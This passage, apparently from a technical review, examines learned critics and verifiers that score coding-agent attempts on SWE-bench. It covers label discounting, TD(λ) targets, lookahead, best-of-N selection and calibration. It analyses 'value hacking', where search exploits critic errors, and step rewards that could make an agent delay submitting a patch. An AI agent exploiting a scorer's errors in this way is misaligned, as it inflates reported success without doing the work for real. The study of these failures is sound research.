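| 7 | Submits | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The useless second step has a higher label than the useful first one because it is nearer the end. If the agent had skipped it, the attempt would have been one step shorter and the label for step 1 would have been 0.951 instead of 0.941. Discounting therefore penalizes the detour, but it does so by lowering the label of the step before it. The labels also don't measure how much each step contributed. The second edit finished the repair, yet its label is only 0.01 higher than the label for running the tests.

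These numbers are nearly useless for judging the individual steps of a single attempt, and become informative only when a model has to fit the labels of many attempts at once.

### What squared error learns from bad labels

Zainullina and colleagues trained their critic with squared error. Suppose that many attempts pass through the same situation and take the same action, and that the critic gives them all the score f while their labels y vary. The expected loss is then

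E[(f − y)²] = (f − E[y])² + Var(y).

The variance doesn't depend on f, so the critic's error is smallest when f equals E[y], the average label. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) proved this for mathematics, with the final 0 or 1 copied unchanged to every line of a solution (γ = 1). The average label is then the probability of reaching a correct answer. The paper also used a value model trained only on final results to guide a search. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 11% of the puzzles on its own and 78.7% when the value model chose among its partial solutions.

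If every successful attempt in the seven-step example takes seven steps, averaging corrects the ranking by scoring the useful search at step 1 above the irrelevant file at step 2. The search leaves a 0.45 chance of success, so its average label is 0.45 × 0.941, or 0.424. The irrelevant file leaves a 0.43 chance, so its average is 0.43 × 0.951, or 0.409. The gap is much wider in the comparison used for lookahead. Opening the relevant file straight after the search leaves a 0.62 chance of success with four steps to go, which averages 0.596, against 0.409 for the irrelevant file.

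Real attempts don't pass through the same situation, though, so the critic can average only over histories that its layers represent in similar ways, which the proof doesn't cover. For example, it might group attempts in which the agent opened a file that the error message didn't mention. If it groups situations badly, it averages over ones that should be separate. All the steps of an attempt also share one test result, so there are fewer results to learn from than labels. The 80,000 Nebius trajectories contain only 80,000 results, from about 6,500 issues, or roughly 12 attempts per issue.

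Zainullina and colleagues collected these trajectories over several rounds. In each round, they ran their current agent on all the training issues, tested its patches, added both successes and failures to the critic's data, and fine-tuned the agent on selected successes. The data therefore come from agents of different ability, so an average over all the data would not describe any single agent.

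A critic could also credit an action that makes no difference. For example, a strong agent might succeed 60% of the time from some point and a weak one 20%, whatever either does next. The strong agent runs the tests at that point in 80% of its attempts and the weak one in 20%. With equal numbers of attempts from each, those that include running the tests succeed 52% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) and the others 28%. A critic that cannot tell the agents apart would learn that running the tests raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points, although in this example it has no effect and is only a sign of which agent is at work.

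Zainullina and colleagues prevent this by naming the policy in the critic's system prompt. The critic can then learn to score one agent 0.6 and the other 0.2, regardless of the action. For GPT-4o, they used the name "gpt-4o", which the critic had never seen because GPT-4o had produced none of the training data. The critic's scores for GPT-4o must rest on what it had learned about other agents and whatever the history shows about that agent.

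### A chance of success mixed with a length

With γ below 1, the average label is no longer a probability. If p is the chance of success and L is the number of steps remaining after the action, squared error leads the critic towards

p × E[γ^L | success].

The second factor measures how soon the successes arrive. With γ = 0.99, an action with a 70% chance of success and 5 steps to go scores 0.70 × 0.99⁵, or 0.67, while one with an 80% chance and 40 steps to go scores 0.54. A critic using this γ would rank the first action higher, even though it is more likely to fail. At the start of a 100-step repair that is certain to succeed, the correct score is 0.37.

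A preference for short attempts can usefully discourage aimless searching, but it also discourages checking. If an agent could submit now with a 0.90 chance of success, running one more test first is worthwhile at γ = 0.99 only if it raises that chance above 0.909. The required gain is small for one check but adds up in an attempt that needs many. Zainullina and colleagues got better results as γ approached 1.

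Nebius set the discount factor of its 2024 critic to γ = 0.85 so that an agent could not raise its total reward by delaying submission. The test result was worth 20 points, and GPT-4o, instructed to recognize clearly poor actions, gave each ordinary step 0 or 1. These small rewards were meant to help the critic learn from fewer trajectories (it had about 21,000, of which 8,300 were successful), but they could also make delay the higher-scoring choice. With γ = 0.99, an agent with a correct patch could submit it for 20 points or take one more acceptable step first, for 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8. With γ = 0.85, taking the extra step yields only 1 + 0.85 × 20 = 18.

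These rewards favor submitting immediately only when the patch is fairly likely to be right. If its chance of being right is p, submitting is worth 20p points on average, and taking one more acceptable step first is worth 1 + 17p if that step doesn't improve the patch. Waiting is therefore worth more whenever p is below one third, so a critic that learned these rewards perfectly would rate waiting above submitting a poor patch. An agent with a 90% chance of success would gain nothing from a check that made success certain, because 1 + 17 equals the 18 points it already expects. The 2025 critic was trained on the test result alone, without the step rewards.

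Like squared error, cross-entropy on a label between 0 and 1 is lowest when the prediction equals the average label. Nebius reported in 2024 that neither cross-entropy losses nor predicting advantages directly brought a consistent benefit. OpenHands switched to a classification loss for its later critic.

### Using the critic's own predictions as labels

A single test result is a noisy label for an early step. The same good search may be followed by a correct repair in one attempt and a careless edit in the next, so its label may be 0.94 the first time and 0 the second. The critic can average out this noise only over many attempts. Temporal-difference (TD) learning reduces the noise by replacing some or all of the final result with the critic's current estimate for the next step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this bootstrapping, because the estimate moves towards a target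 that the same model helped to produce. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, uses the actual final result.

Zainullina and colleagues use a blend of the two, known as TD(λ). When the only reward comes at the end, the target for every step before the last is

G_t = γ[(1 − λ)Q_{t+1} + λG_{t+1}],

where Q_{t+1} is the critic's current prediction for the next action, G_{t+1} is the target already computed for that action, and the last action's target is the test result. The calculation runs backwards from the end. With λ = 1 the critic's predictions drop out and the discounted test result remains. With λ = 0 the target is just γ times the next prediction. Zainullina and colleagues settled on λ = 0.7.

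Suppose that the critic's predictions for the seven steps equal the chances of success in the table above, and that γ = 0.99. In the successful attempt, the critic predicts 0.70 for the first edit (step 4), whose own target works out at 0.898. The target for step 3, opening the relevant file, is then

G₃ = 0.99 × (0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.898) = 0.830.

The next table compares this attempt with one that is identical up to step 4 but then submits too early, with two tests still failing. The critic's assumed prediction for that early submission is 0.30.

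| Step | Success, test result only | Success, λ = 0.7 | Failure, test result only | Failure, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.650 | 0 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.951 | 0.753 | 0 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.961 | 0.830 | 0 | 0.270 |
| 4 | 0.970 | 0.898 | 0 | 0.089 |

Opening the right file was equally sensible in both attempts. Using the test result alone, its label is 0.961 in the successful attempt and 0 in the failed one, while its TD targets are 0.830 and 0.270. In the failed attempt, the early steps keep part of their credit, and the edit just before the bad submission has the lowest of the four targets. In the successful attempt, the useless second step still has a higher target than the first step, so this method also depends on averaging to get the order right.

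The drawback is that the critic's mistakes enter its own labels. Early in training, the new head's predictions are meaningless, yet 30% of each step's target comes directly from them. The total share from predictions grows with the number of steps remaining, because the final result has a weight of only 0.7^L at a step with L steps left, which is under 3% once L is 10 or more. For most of a 47-step attempt, the critic therefore learns almost entirely from its own predictions for the next few steps, and the test result's influence reaches the early steps through repeated updates.

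That takes training time, and Zainullina and colleagues suspect that smaller datasets don't allow enough of it for the predictions to settle. This may be why Nebius found no advantage in bootstrapped targets in 2024, when it used about a quarter as many trajectories, although the discount and the rewards were also different.

Murphy also warns that TD learning with a neural network can diverge, a risk that Monte Carlo estimation avoids and that is greatest when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Nebius's data came from many policies, but each target uses the next action the same agent took, and the critic is given that agent's name. In effect, the critic evaluates each agent on that agent's own attempts.

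The published OpenHands formula computes a plain discounted return, the λ = 1 case, although OpenHands calls its method temporal-difference learning as well, and Hu and Chong list both its critic and the Nebius critic under that heading. Applying r_t = γ r_{t+1} repeatedly from the last step T gives r_t = γ^(T−t) · r_T, which contains no prediction by the critic. Unless the training code did something the formula leaves out, only the Nebius critic learned from its own estimates, and the OpenHands critic had to average out the full noise of the test results.

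### OpenHands picks the best of five

OpenHands used its critic to choose among finished attempts. It had trained the critic on runs from SWE-Gym, a separate collection of tasks, to keep benchmark answers out of the training data. The OpenHands agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made up to five attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, with enough randomness to make them differ. OpenHands discarded patches that failed regression tests or tests written to reproduce the reported bug, then submitted the remaining patch with the highest critic score. The resolve rate rose from 60.6% (303 tasks) with one attempt to 66.4% (332 tasks) with five, and the gain was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of attempts.

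The test filter accounts for some of those 29 tasks, because discarding patches that break existing features would improve the result even if the final choice were random. The post gives no figure for the filter alone. It also reports, without numbers, that the trained critic worked better than asking an existing model such as Claude to choose.

The experiment also provides little evidence about step scores, because the critic judged only finished attempts and could do that well while scoring early steps badly. Later work has repeated the approach with smaller models. *Orchard* (2026) reports that using a 4-billion-parameter value model to choose among six attempts raised the resolve rate on Verified from 69.7% to 73.0%. The model was trained on coding attempts left over from earlier experiments. OpenHands hoped that its critic would generalize beyond the benchmark, but *A Rubric-Supervised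 Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that critics trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than chance at predicting results in real use.

OpenHands also had plans for the intermediate scores, including lookahead and prompting the agent to correct its course when its score fell during a run. With a discounted score, watching only for a fall can miss an attempt that is going worse than expected. An attempt that is going as expected gets closer to its end with every step, so at γ = 0.99 its score should rise by about 1% each time. If an agent's score is 0.60 and is still 0.60 twenty steps later, it hasn't fallen, but an attempt going as expected would have reached 0.73 by then.

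## What the 2025 critics gained in search and where they were fooled

OpenHands used its critic only to choose among finished attempts. Zainullina and colleagues also used theirs to choose actions while the agent was working, which makes use of the scores for individual steps. Using the critic in both ways more than doubled their agent's resolve rate, but its scores also rose during attempts that later failed.

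### Why a running container is hard to restore

Tree search, which SWE-Search used, returns to earlier points in an attempt, so the scaffold has to restore both the container's files and the programs that were running in it. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if its state can't be saved and reloaded at an arbitrary step and every action changes that state in place.

Docker, the container software they used, saves running programs with a tool called CRIU, which writes their memory to disk and later rebuilds the processes. Zainullina and colleagues warn that, besides losing shared memory, rebuilt processes can come back with new ID numbers or without their parent process, so an agent's command to stop a test server it had started in the background might no longer work. Docker also lists other limits, such as a checkpoint failing when the container has an external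 terminal attached.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, say that CRIU captures process IDs and the rest of the process tree, but they object, mainly to its overhead and the special privileges it needs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses CRIU to branch the runs of agents that operate a web browser, but cautions that its before-and-after checks cannot prove that the two states are equivalent.

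SWE-Search avoided the problem by restoring only the files, which works as long as no program is running. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a running program keeps file contents in memory after the restore has removed them from the disk. In its experiments, replaying all earlier commands in a fresh container took an average of 14.2 seconds per restore, in search trees at most 15 steps deep.

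Engineers have since loosened this constraint. Dong and colleagues built a sandbox that restores files and process memory together in about 2 milliseconds, because it saves only what changed between steps. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that Zainullina and colleagues had suggested for replay. It forbids background processes, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on the disk, and it saves the disk after every turn. Branching from saved steps raised Claude Sonnet 5's resolve rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks, from 46.9% to 82.3%. The search uses the verifier's feedback on each failed attempt, such as which tests failed, so the gain doesn't show what a critic could do without the tests.

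### Two searches that never go back

The 2025 experiments used two search methods that don't backtrack, one-step lookahead and trajectory selection. In lookahead, the critic scores K candidate actions at every step, and the agent runs only the one with the highest score. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) restates the classical result behind this method, that always taking the action with the highest action value improves on the original policy. The result assumes exact action values, but a trained critic only estimates them. Lookahead also can't undo a bad choice or choose an action that the policy did not write.

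In trajectory selection, the agent makes N complete attempts, each in a fresh container, and the scaffold submits the one whose last action has the highest score. The attempts can run at the same time, but together they use N times as much compute as a single attempt.

### Results on 50 tasks

Zainullina and colleagues tested both methods on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Lookahead used four candidate actions per step. The agent sometimes ran out of context before submitting anything, so they also tried restarting it from scratch, up to ten more times, until it submitted. The table gives resolve rates in percent, with the standard error of the mean where they report one.

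| Search | Qwen agent | Qwen agent, restarted until it submits | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 ± 1.08 | 22.8 ± 1.05 | 22.0 ± 1.54 |
| Lookahead | 26.8 ± 1.08 | 32.4 ± 0.89 | 27.2 ± 1.20 |
| Selection among 5 | 27.2 ± 0.10 | 32.3 ± 0.06 | 34.0 |
| Selection among 10 | 31.3 ± 0.12 | 37.6 ± 0.04 | – |
| Lookahead and selection among 5 | 36.5 ± 0.11 | 40.0 ± 0.06 | 40.0 |
| Lookahead and selection among 10 | 41.7 ± 0.13 | 44.1 ± 0.05 | – |

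Lookahead in a single attempt did about as well as choosing among five complete attempts, so it gained ten points with much less compute. Besides making the agent more reliable on tasks it already solved occasionally, lookahead helped it solve new ones. Over 15 runs, the agent solved 60% of the tasks at least once with lookahead and 44% without it. Restarting, which needs no critic, raised the unaided agent's score by 6.6 points and took about 1.65 extra attempts per task.

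The critic passed over many correct patches. Perfect selection among five attempts by the unaided Qwen agent would have solved 33.6% of the tasks. The critic's selections solved 27.2%, closing 63% of the gap between random and perfect selection. For GPT-4o, the critic closed half the gap. Prompted models in *Blind Spots* (2026) closed between 28% and 65% of the gap when choosing among 32 attempts at command-line tasks.

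The standard errors for selection (±0.12) and lookahead (±1.08) are not comparable. The lookahead error reflects ten runs with different random seeds. An average of ten runs on 50 tasks can change only in steps of 0.2 points, so the 31.27% for selection must come from more draws, probably from one pool of attempts. None of the standard errors account for which 50 tasks were sampled, which could shift a result near 40% by up to 7 points. This affects comparisons between methods less, because every method was tested on the same tasks.

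GPT-4o was a harder test because the critic had not been trained on its attempts. Choosing among five attempts helped GPT-4o about as much as it helped the Qwen agent (12 points versus 11), but lookahead helped only half as much (5.2 points versus 10.6). The critic apparently failed to recognize good intermediate steps by an unfamiliar agent, since its scores stayed flat through the middle of successful attempts by unaided GPT-4o. It could still judge finished attempts, where it had more evidence. Even for GPT-4o, lookahead with the trained critic worked better than the method Nebius tried in 2024, when it asked GPT-4o itself to choose among candidate actions and saw no benefit.

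On all 500 tasks of Verified, the Qwen agent reached 40.8% with eight candidates per step and 15 attempts per task, then the best result for a system built on open-weight models. The 2024 version had scored 40.6% with ten attempts and a critic trained on about a quarter as much data. The newer system therefore gained only 0.2 points with more attempts and training data, though the agent had also changed. The 2024 system had scored 48% on a 50-task sample, and Nebius attributed part of its drop on the full set to having tuned the search settings on those same 50 tasks. The 2025 team again compared settings on that sample.

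These absolute scores are now out of date. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) starts from MiniMax-M2.7, an agent that solves 75.5% of Verified without a critic.

### What made a critic more useful

Zainullina and colleagues judged each variant of the critic by how well the Qwen agent did when using it for lookahead. The agent did best with λ = 0.7, better than with labels taken only from the test result (λ = 1) or labels that depended only on the critic's next prediction (λ = 0).

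With λ fixed at 1, success rose and attempts became longer as the discount factor γ approached 1. The team read the attempts and found that agents guided by a critic with a low γ skipped steps such as reproducing the bug and running tests, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on discounting.

Sampling more candidates per step helped up to K = 8, and then the gains levelled off. With few candidates, a higher sampling temperature worked better, which makes the candidates more varied. In the 2024 experiments, Nebius saw no gain beyond four candidates and found that the actions got worse when the temperature was too high.

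The size of the critic mattered too, though by how much is less certain.

| Model the critic was built from | Resolve rate with lookahead (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.8 ± 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22.8 ± 1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.0 ± 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.2 ± 1.08 |
| No critic | 16.2 ± 1.08 |

Only the largest Llama critic clearly outperformed the small ones. It was also the only critic whose training settings Zainullina and colleagues tuned, and they reused those settings for the others. The Qwen2.5 72B critic beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama critic by 1.8 points, little more than the standard error of that difference. Even with the smallest critic, the agent scored four points higher than with none.

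Critics tended to do worse when trained on fewer attempts, down to a quarter of the full set, again without new tuning. More data also helped in *SWE-Lego* (2026), which scored finished attempts. Tripling the training attempts from 6,000 to 18,000 raised the result of choosing among 16 attempts from 47.6% to 49.6%. A larger scorer made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter agent but helped with a 32-billion one, possibly because a stronger agent's mistakes are harder to spot.

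### Value hacking

The critic gave successful attempts higher scores than failed ones on average, and the gap grew as an attempt went on. A small gap existed even at the start, so the critic could partly predict a task's difficulty from its description. With lookahead, however, the average score of failed attempts rose as well. Zainullina and colleagues call this value hacking, though it involves no intent by the policy to deceive the critic. The scaffold keeps the action with the highest score, which can be high because the action is good or because the critic has overrated it.

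Suppose four candidate actions each leave a 0.40 chance of success, and the critic's scores are right on average but typically off by 0.10. The scores might be 0.33, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.51. The scaffold executes the action with the highest score and records 0.51, though the real chance of success is still 0.40. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score comes out as follows:

| Candidates | Average of the highest score | Real chance of success |
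|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Lookahead can still help when the candidates differ. If one of the four candidates leaves a 0.50 chance of success and the other three leave 0.40, the critic picks the best one 55% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. This raises the average chance of success from 0.425 to 0.455, but the average recorded score rises from 0.425 to 0.54, so most of the apparent gain is error.

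Rare but large errors do more damage. A critic might greatly overrate 2% of all actions, perhaps because its training data contained nothing like them. Without lookahead, these errors have no effect because no decision depends on the scores. With four candidates at each of 47 steps, the critic would score 188 actions, with a 98% chance of greatly overrating at least one. If an overrated action gets the highest score at its step, the agent executes it, and it remains in the history used to score every later step.

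Some of the rise in failed attempts' scores may be justified, because lookahead also selects actions that really are better, and these should raise the score even if the attempt fails. One way to separate the two causes would be to check whether about 60% of the attempts scored 0.60 under lookahead succeed. Zainullina and colleagues plotted average scores for successes and failures, which don't show this. They propose retraining the critic over several rounds on the attempts generated by searching with it.

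Comparing candidates at every step also does little for a much stronger agent. When Zou and colleagues had a small untrained model choose among three actions at every step, MiniMax-M2.7's resolve rate rose from 75.5% to 76.4%. When the agent judged its own candidates, the rate was 75.3%. Both changes are within run-to-run variation. The rate reached 77.2% with a trained verifier that asked for alternatives only when it gave the proposed action a low score, which happened on 3.4% of steps. Zou and colleagues suggest that candidates from a single policy may differ too subtly for the verifier to rank, in which case errors in the scores determine most of the choices. Their verifier was trained on a stronger model's ratings instead of test results, so the comparison with the Nebius critic is indirect.

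In the same experiments, Zou and colleagues found that comparing three actions at every step cost 2.0 to 4.0 times as much as a plain run for the two agents they tested. Checking only selected steps with the trained verifier added 9% to 13% to the cost. Zainullina and colleagues had expected lookahead to add little to the cost of a run.

### Critics that reason before they judge

Nebius' 2025 paper *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* attributes two problems to the critic's design: value hacking in lookahead, and trajectory selection that gets worse as the number of attempts grows. A regression critic scores an attempt in one pass, however complicated the attempt is. Like other regression models, it is badly wrong on some unusual inputs, and a search for high scores will find those inputs. Retraining the critic on what the search finds would help,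 but each round is slow and expensive.

The evidence for the second symptom is weaker than for the first. It comes from the 2024 critic, which sometimes gave strange attempts high scores, so more attempts gave it more chances to pick one. When lookahead had guided the attempts, the same critic's choices kept improving as the number of attempts grew. The choices of the 2025 regression critic, which was trained on far more data, also improved throughout the range that Zainullina and colleagues tested.

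Evidence from mathematics also supports the general argument. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search guided by a learned scorer with repeated sampling, counting a problem as solved if any of the solutions was correct. On MATH, a search guided by predicted success did better than repeated sampling with one solution, but worse with four and about 20 points worse with 32. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the scorer at some stage discarded every candidate that could still have led to the right answer. The losses were worse on harder and less familiar problems.

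Nebius's alternative is a language model that reads a finished attempt, writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict of good or bad. Nebius started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With prompting alone, the model accepted too many bad patches. Nebius then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Since most attempts in the data had failed, the model soon answered "bad" every time, regardless of its reasoning. Training on equal numbers of good and bad attempts stopped that, but the model was still too lenient.

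Wrongly accepting a patch is costly in selection, because one overrated failure can displace a correct attempt. Nebius therefore changed the rewards to 0.8 for accepting a good patch, 1 for rejecting a bad one, −0.5 for accepting a bad one and 0 for rejecting a good one. If the model thinks that a patch is right with probability p, "good" earns more on average when

0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) > 1 − p,

which means p above 0.65. A stricter version, with 0.5 for accepting a good patch and −1 for accepting a bad one, moves the threshold to 0.80. Under the original rewards it was 0.50.

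A yes-or-no verdict can't rank ten attempts, so Nebius ran the reasoning critic ten times on each attempt and used the share of "good" verdicts as its score. On ten attempts at each of the same 50 tasks, the best of the "strict" critics, those trained to avoid false acceptances, chose better than all the others, including the regression critic. The reasoning critic trained with equal rewards did worst, so reasoning alone was not enough. The strict critics were also ahead on attempts from a different scaffold and different agents, though only slightly when the agent was more capable. The regression critic still did better than chance on these attempts, which surprised Nebius because they were so unfamiliar.

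These results support using reasoning critics to judge finished attempts, but they don't isolate reasoning as the cause. The two kinds of critic differed in base model and training method, and the reasoning critic's score was an average over ten samples, while the regression critic gave a single score. A regression critic built from the same 32-billion-parameter model and trained on the same attempts would have made a fairer comparison. Written reasoning also doesn't guarantee sound judgment. In one published example, a strict critic rejected a patch to the documentation tool Sphinx that had passed the tests. Its reasoning included the claim that `not None` is false in Python, when it is true.

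A critic that only reads the attempt cannot catch some mistakes. In a Django task, the agent changed a function and tested it successfully, but never discovered a wrapper function in another file that needed the same change. The hidden tests called the wrapper, and nothing in the attempt mentioned it. Nebius concluded that further progress might require running the proposed patches or getting agents to check their own work more thoroughly.

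Value hacking during lookahead remained untested because the reasoning critics scored only whole attempts. Nebius could reward the critic for correct verdicts on finished attempts, which can be checked against test results, but there is no such check for a single action. Nebius proposed estimating each action's advantage from sampled continuations and training the critic to pick the best action. In a repository, this would again require restoring a container mid-run.

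## Reward models that answer in words, from September 2025

Nebius's reasoning critics ended each analysis with one word, good or bad. Developers can also train a language model to answer with only that word and use the word's probability as a score. This kind of verifier (a model that judges whether an attempt succeeded) needs no new output layer. From September 2025, researchers also had models write sentences of advice to an agent during its run, often without a numeric score.

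### Yes or no as a score

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, published 2,438 Python tasks with runnable repositories and trained a verifier on attempts at them. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the issue and the whole attempt, then a question about whether the agent solved the problem, and learns to predict YES or NO as the next word. The score uses the log probabilities of the two answers, l_y and l_n:

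r = exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

This is closer to a scalar head than it looks. The unembedding layer has a separate row of weights for each word, which it multiplies by the vector h, so the formula above equals

r = σ((u_yes − u_no) · h), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

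where u_yes and u_no are the rows for the two answers. Their difference does the job of the scalar head's weights w, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The main difference is in where training starts. A new scalar head has to learn its weights from nothing, while these two rows come from a model that has already read countless questions with yes-or-no answers. That should help when data are scarce, and Pan and colleagues had only 2,636 attempts, compared with Nebius's 80,000. A scalar head is more flexible about its target, though. It can fit a discounted return or a sum of rewards above 1, whereas YES and NO suit a finished attempt that either passed or failed.

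When the verifier chose among 16 attempts, the agent's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 was correct on 42.8% of tasks. With eight attempts, the resolve rate was 29.8% when the verifier was trained with LoRA and 27.2% when all its weights were trained, possibly because LoRA limits overfitting. The resolve rate levelled off at around 22% when the verifier was trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude, but reached about 27% when Pan and colleagues mixed in the agent's own attempts.

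Half of the training attempts were successes, although the agent succeeded only about a fifth of the time. A model that had learned this balanced pool perfectly would score the agent's real attempts too high. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 in the balanced pool. With a real success rate of 20.6%, those odds are multiplied by 0.206/0.794, which gives about 1 to 1, or a 51% chance that the attempt is correct. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect which attempt the verifier picks, but it could matter if the score were used as a reward.

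### Equally good at picking, unequal in training

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) worked on this problem in *SWE-RM* with a much larger yes/no verifier, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It reads a complete attempt and its final patch, up to 256,000 tokens, and gives the whole attempt one score. Their central finding is still relevant to any learned reward, including one for single steps.

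Two early verifiers, A and B, were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. A raised the resolve rate by 4.7 points and B by 4.5. When the same verifiers supplied the rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. Training uses the score of every attempt, whereas picking the best one depends only on which score is highest.

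Shum and colleagues explain the difference with two further measurements. One, which they call classification accuracy, is how well the verifier separates successes from failures. They measure it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

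The other is calibration, meaning that about 70% of attempts scored 0.70 really succeed. To measure it, they sort the scores into ten bins and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share correct in bin m − average score in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of attempts in bin m and n is the total. Verifier A's error was a third of B's.

Two scorers can rank attempts the same way and still train an agent differently. In an invented example, scorers P and Q each score 40 attempts at one task, and training rewards each attempt according to how far its score is above the average.

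| Attempts | Successes | Score from P | Score from Q | P minus its average | Q minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.40 | −0.60 |

Both scorers put the attempts in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.825 and would pick from the same top group. P's calibration error is 0, and Q's is (0.05 + 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.05)/4 = 0.175. The attempts in the third row succeed less often than average, and training with P makes them less likely, but training with Q makes them more likely.

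Some calibration errors are harmless. A scorer that gave each attempt 0.10 less than P would have an error of 0.10, but the last two columns would not change. The training rule in the SWE-RM experiments subtracts the average score of attempts at the same task and divides by their standard deviation, so shifting or scaling all the scores has no effect when they are the whole reward. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that when training compares attempts at one task, an error of any size is harmless if it is the same for every attempt.

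Good calibration isn't enough either. A scorer that gives every attempt the agent's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, but the agent can learn nothing from it. This is a counterexample to Shum and colleagues' argument that a calibrated score produces, on average, the same training update as the true results.

Comparing A and B can't show which property mattered more, because B was worse on both. The two verifiers were also trained on different data. A's 20,000 attempts came from several agents and task collections, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from one task collection and an outside agent, with four failures for every success.

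The AUC also has a weakness as a guide to training, because it compares attempts at different tasks as well as attempts at the same task. A scorer that recognized easy tasks but couldn't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task could still have a high AUC. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the older SWE-Gym verifier had an AUC of 0.776, just below SWE-RM's 0.783. But using the older verifier to choose among 32 attempts solved 51.2% of tasks, no better than a single attempt, while using SWE-RM solved 62.0%. The older verifier's shorter context window may explain part of the gap.

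### What SWE-RM learned from

Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 attempts and kept about 100,000 for training. When trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts, the verifier could make worse choices as the number of candidates grew, as Nebius's 2024 critic had. Training on more than 25,000 attempts improved its choices little, but its scores separated successes from failures more clearly. Increasing the training set from 500 attempts to 100,000 cut the calibration error from 0.481 to about 0.07.

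Another experiment varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the amount of data fixed. The table shows the calibration error on attempts by two agents: Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solves 51.6% of Verified in one attempt, and Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0%.

| Successes to failures | Share of successes in training | Error on Flash | Error on Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.080 | 0.121 |
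| 1:1 | 50% | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.349 | 0.541 |

Much of this pattern probably comes from the mismatch in success rates described above. If the scores from a verifier trained at 1:8 averaged 0.11, they would be about 0.41 too low for Flash and 0.56 too low for Max, close to the errors in the last row. The AUC hardly changed with the ratio, staying between 0.778 and 0.805 on Flash. A simple correction to the scores might therefore have removed much of the error without new training data.

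Mixing attempts from different agents reduced the error on Flash to 0.033, compared with 0.148 for Flash's own attempts alone and 0.113 for Claude's. But on Max, Max's own attempts gave slightly better calibration and selection than the mixture. Among the task collections, SWE-rebench used by itself produced the highest AUC, and it was the main source in the final mixture. The length limit affected selection more than any of these choices. With a 32,000-token window, the verifier could score only 12.5% of Max's attempts, and picking among 32 attempts gave 67.4%, practically the same as a single attempt. With a 256,000-token window, it could score all of Max's attempts, and selection reached 74.4%.

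Wrong labels are a harder problem. The labels came from fail-to-pass tests, and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited such tests in SWE-Gym, one of the collections used. Of the tasks a 9-billion-parameter model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes. About a quarter of the patches that passed were wrong. Shum and colleagues dropped tasks that no agent had solved, which should remove many of the unfair tests. But wrong patches that pass the tests would still teach the verifier to answer YES.

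### Selection gains and a smaller gain in training

The final SWE-RM raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on Verified and Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing among 32 attempts. The gains were smaller when Yao and colleagues had SWE-RM choose among eight attempts by newer agents. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 61.6%, against 58.6% for a random choice, and Qwen 3.6 27B scored 67.6%, against 64.5%. A perfect choice would have given 76.2% and 78.6%, respectively. Yao and colleagues used fewer candidates and a different scaffold, so the smaller gains can't be attributed to the unfamiliar agents alone.

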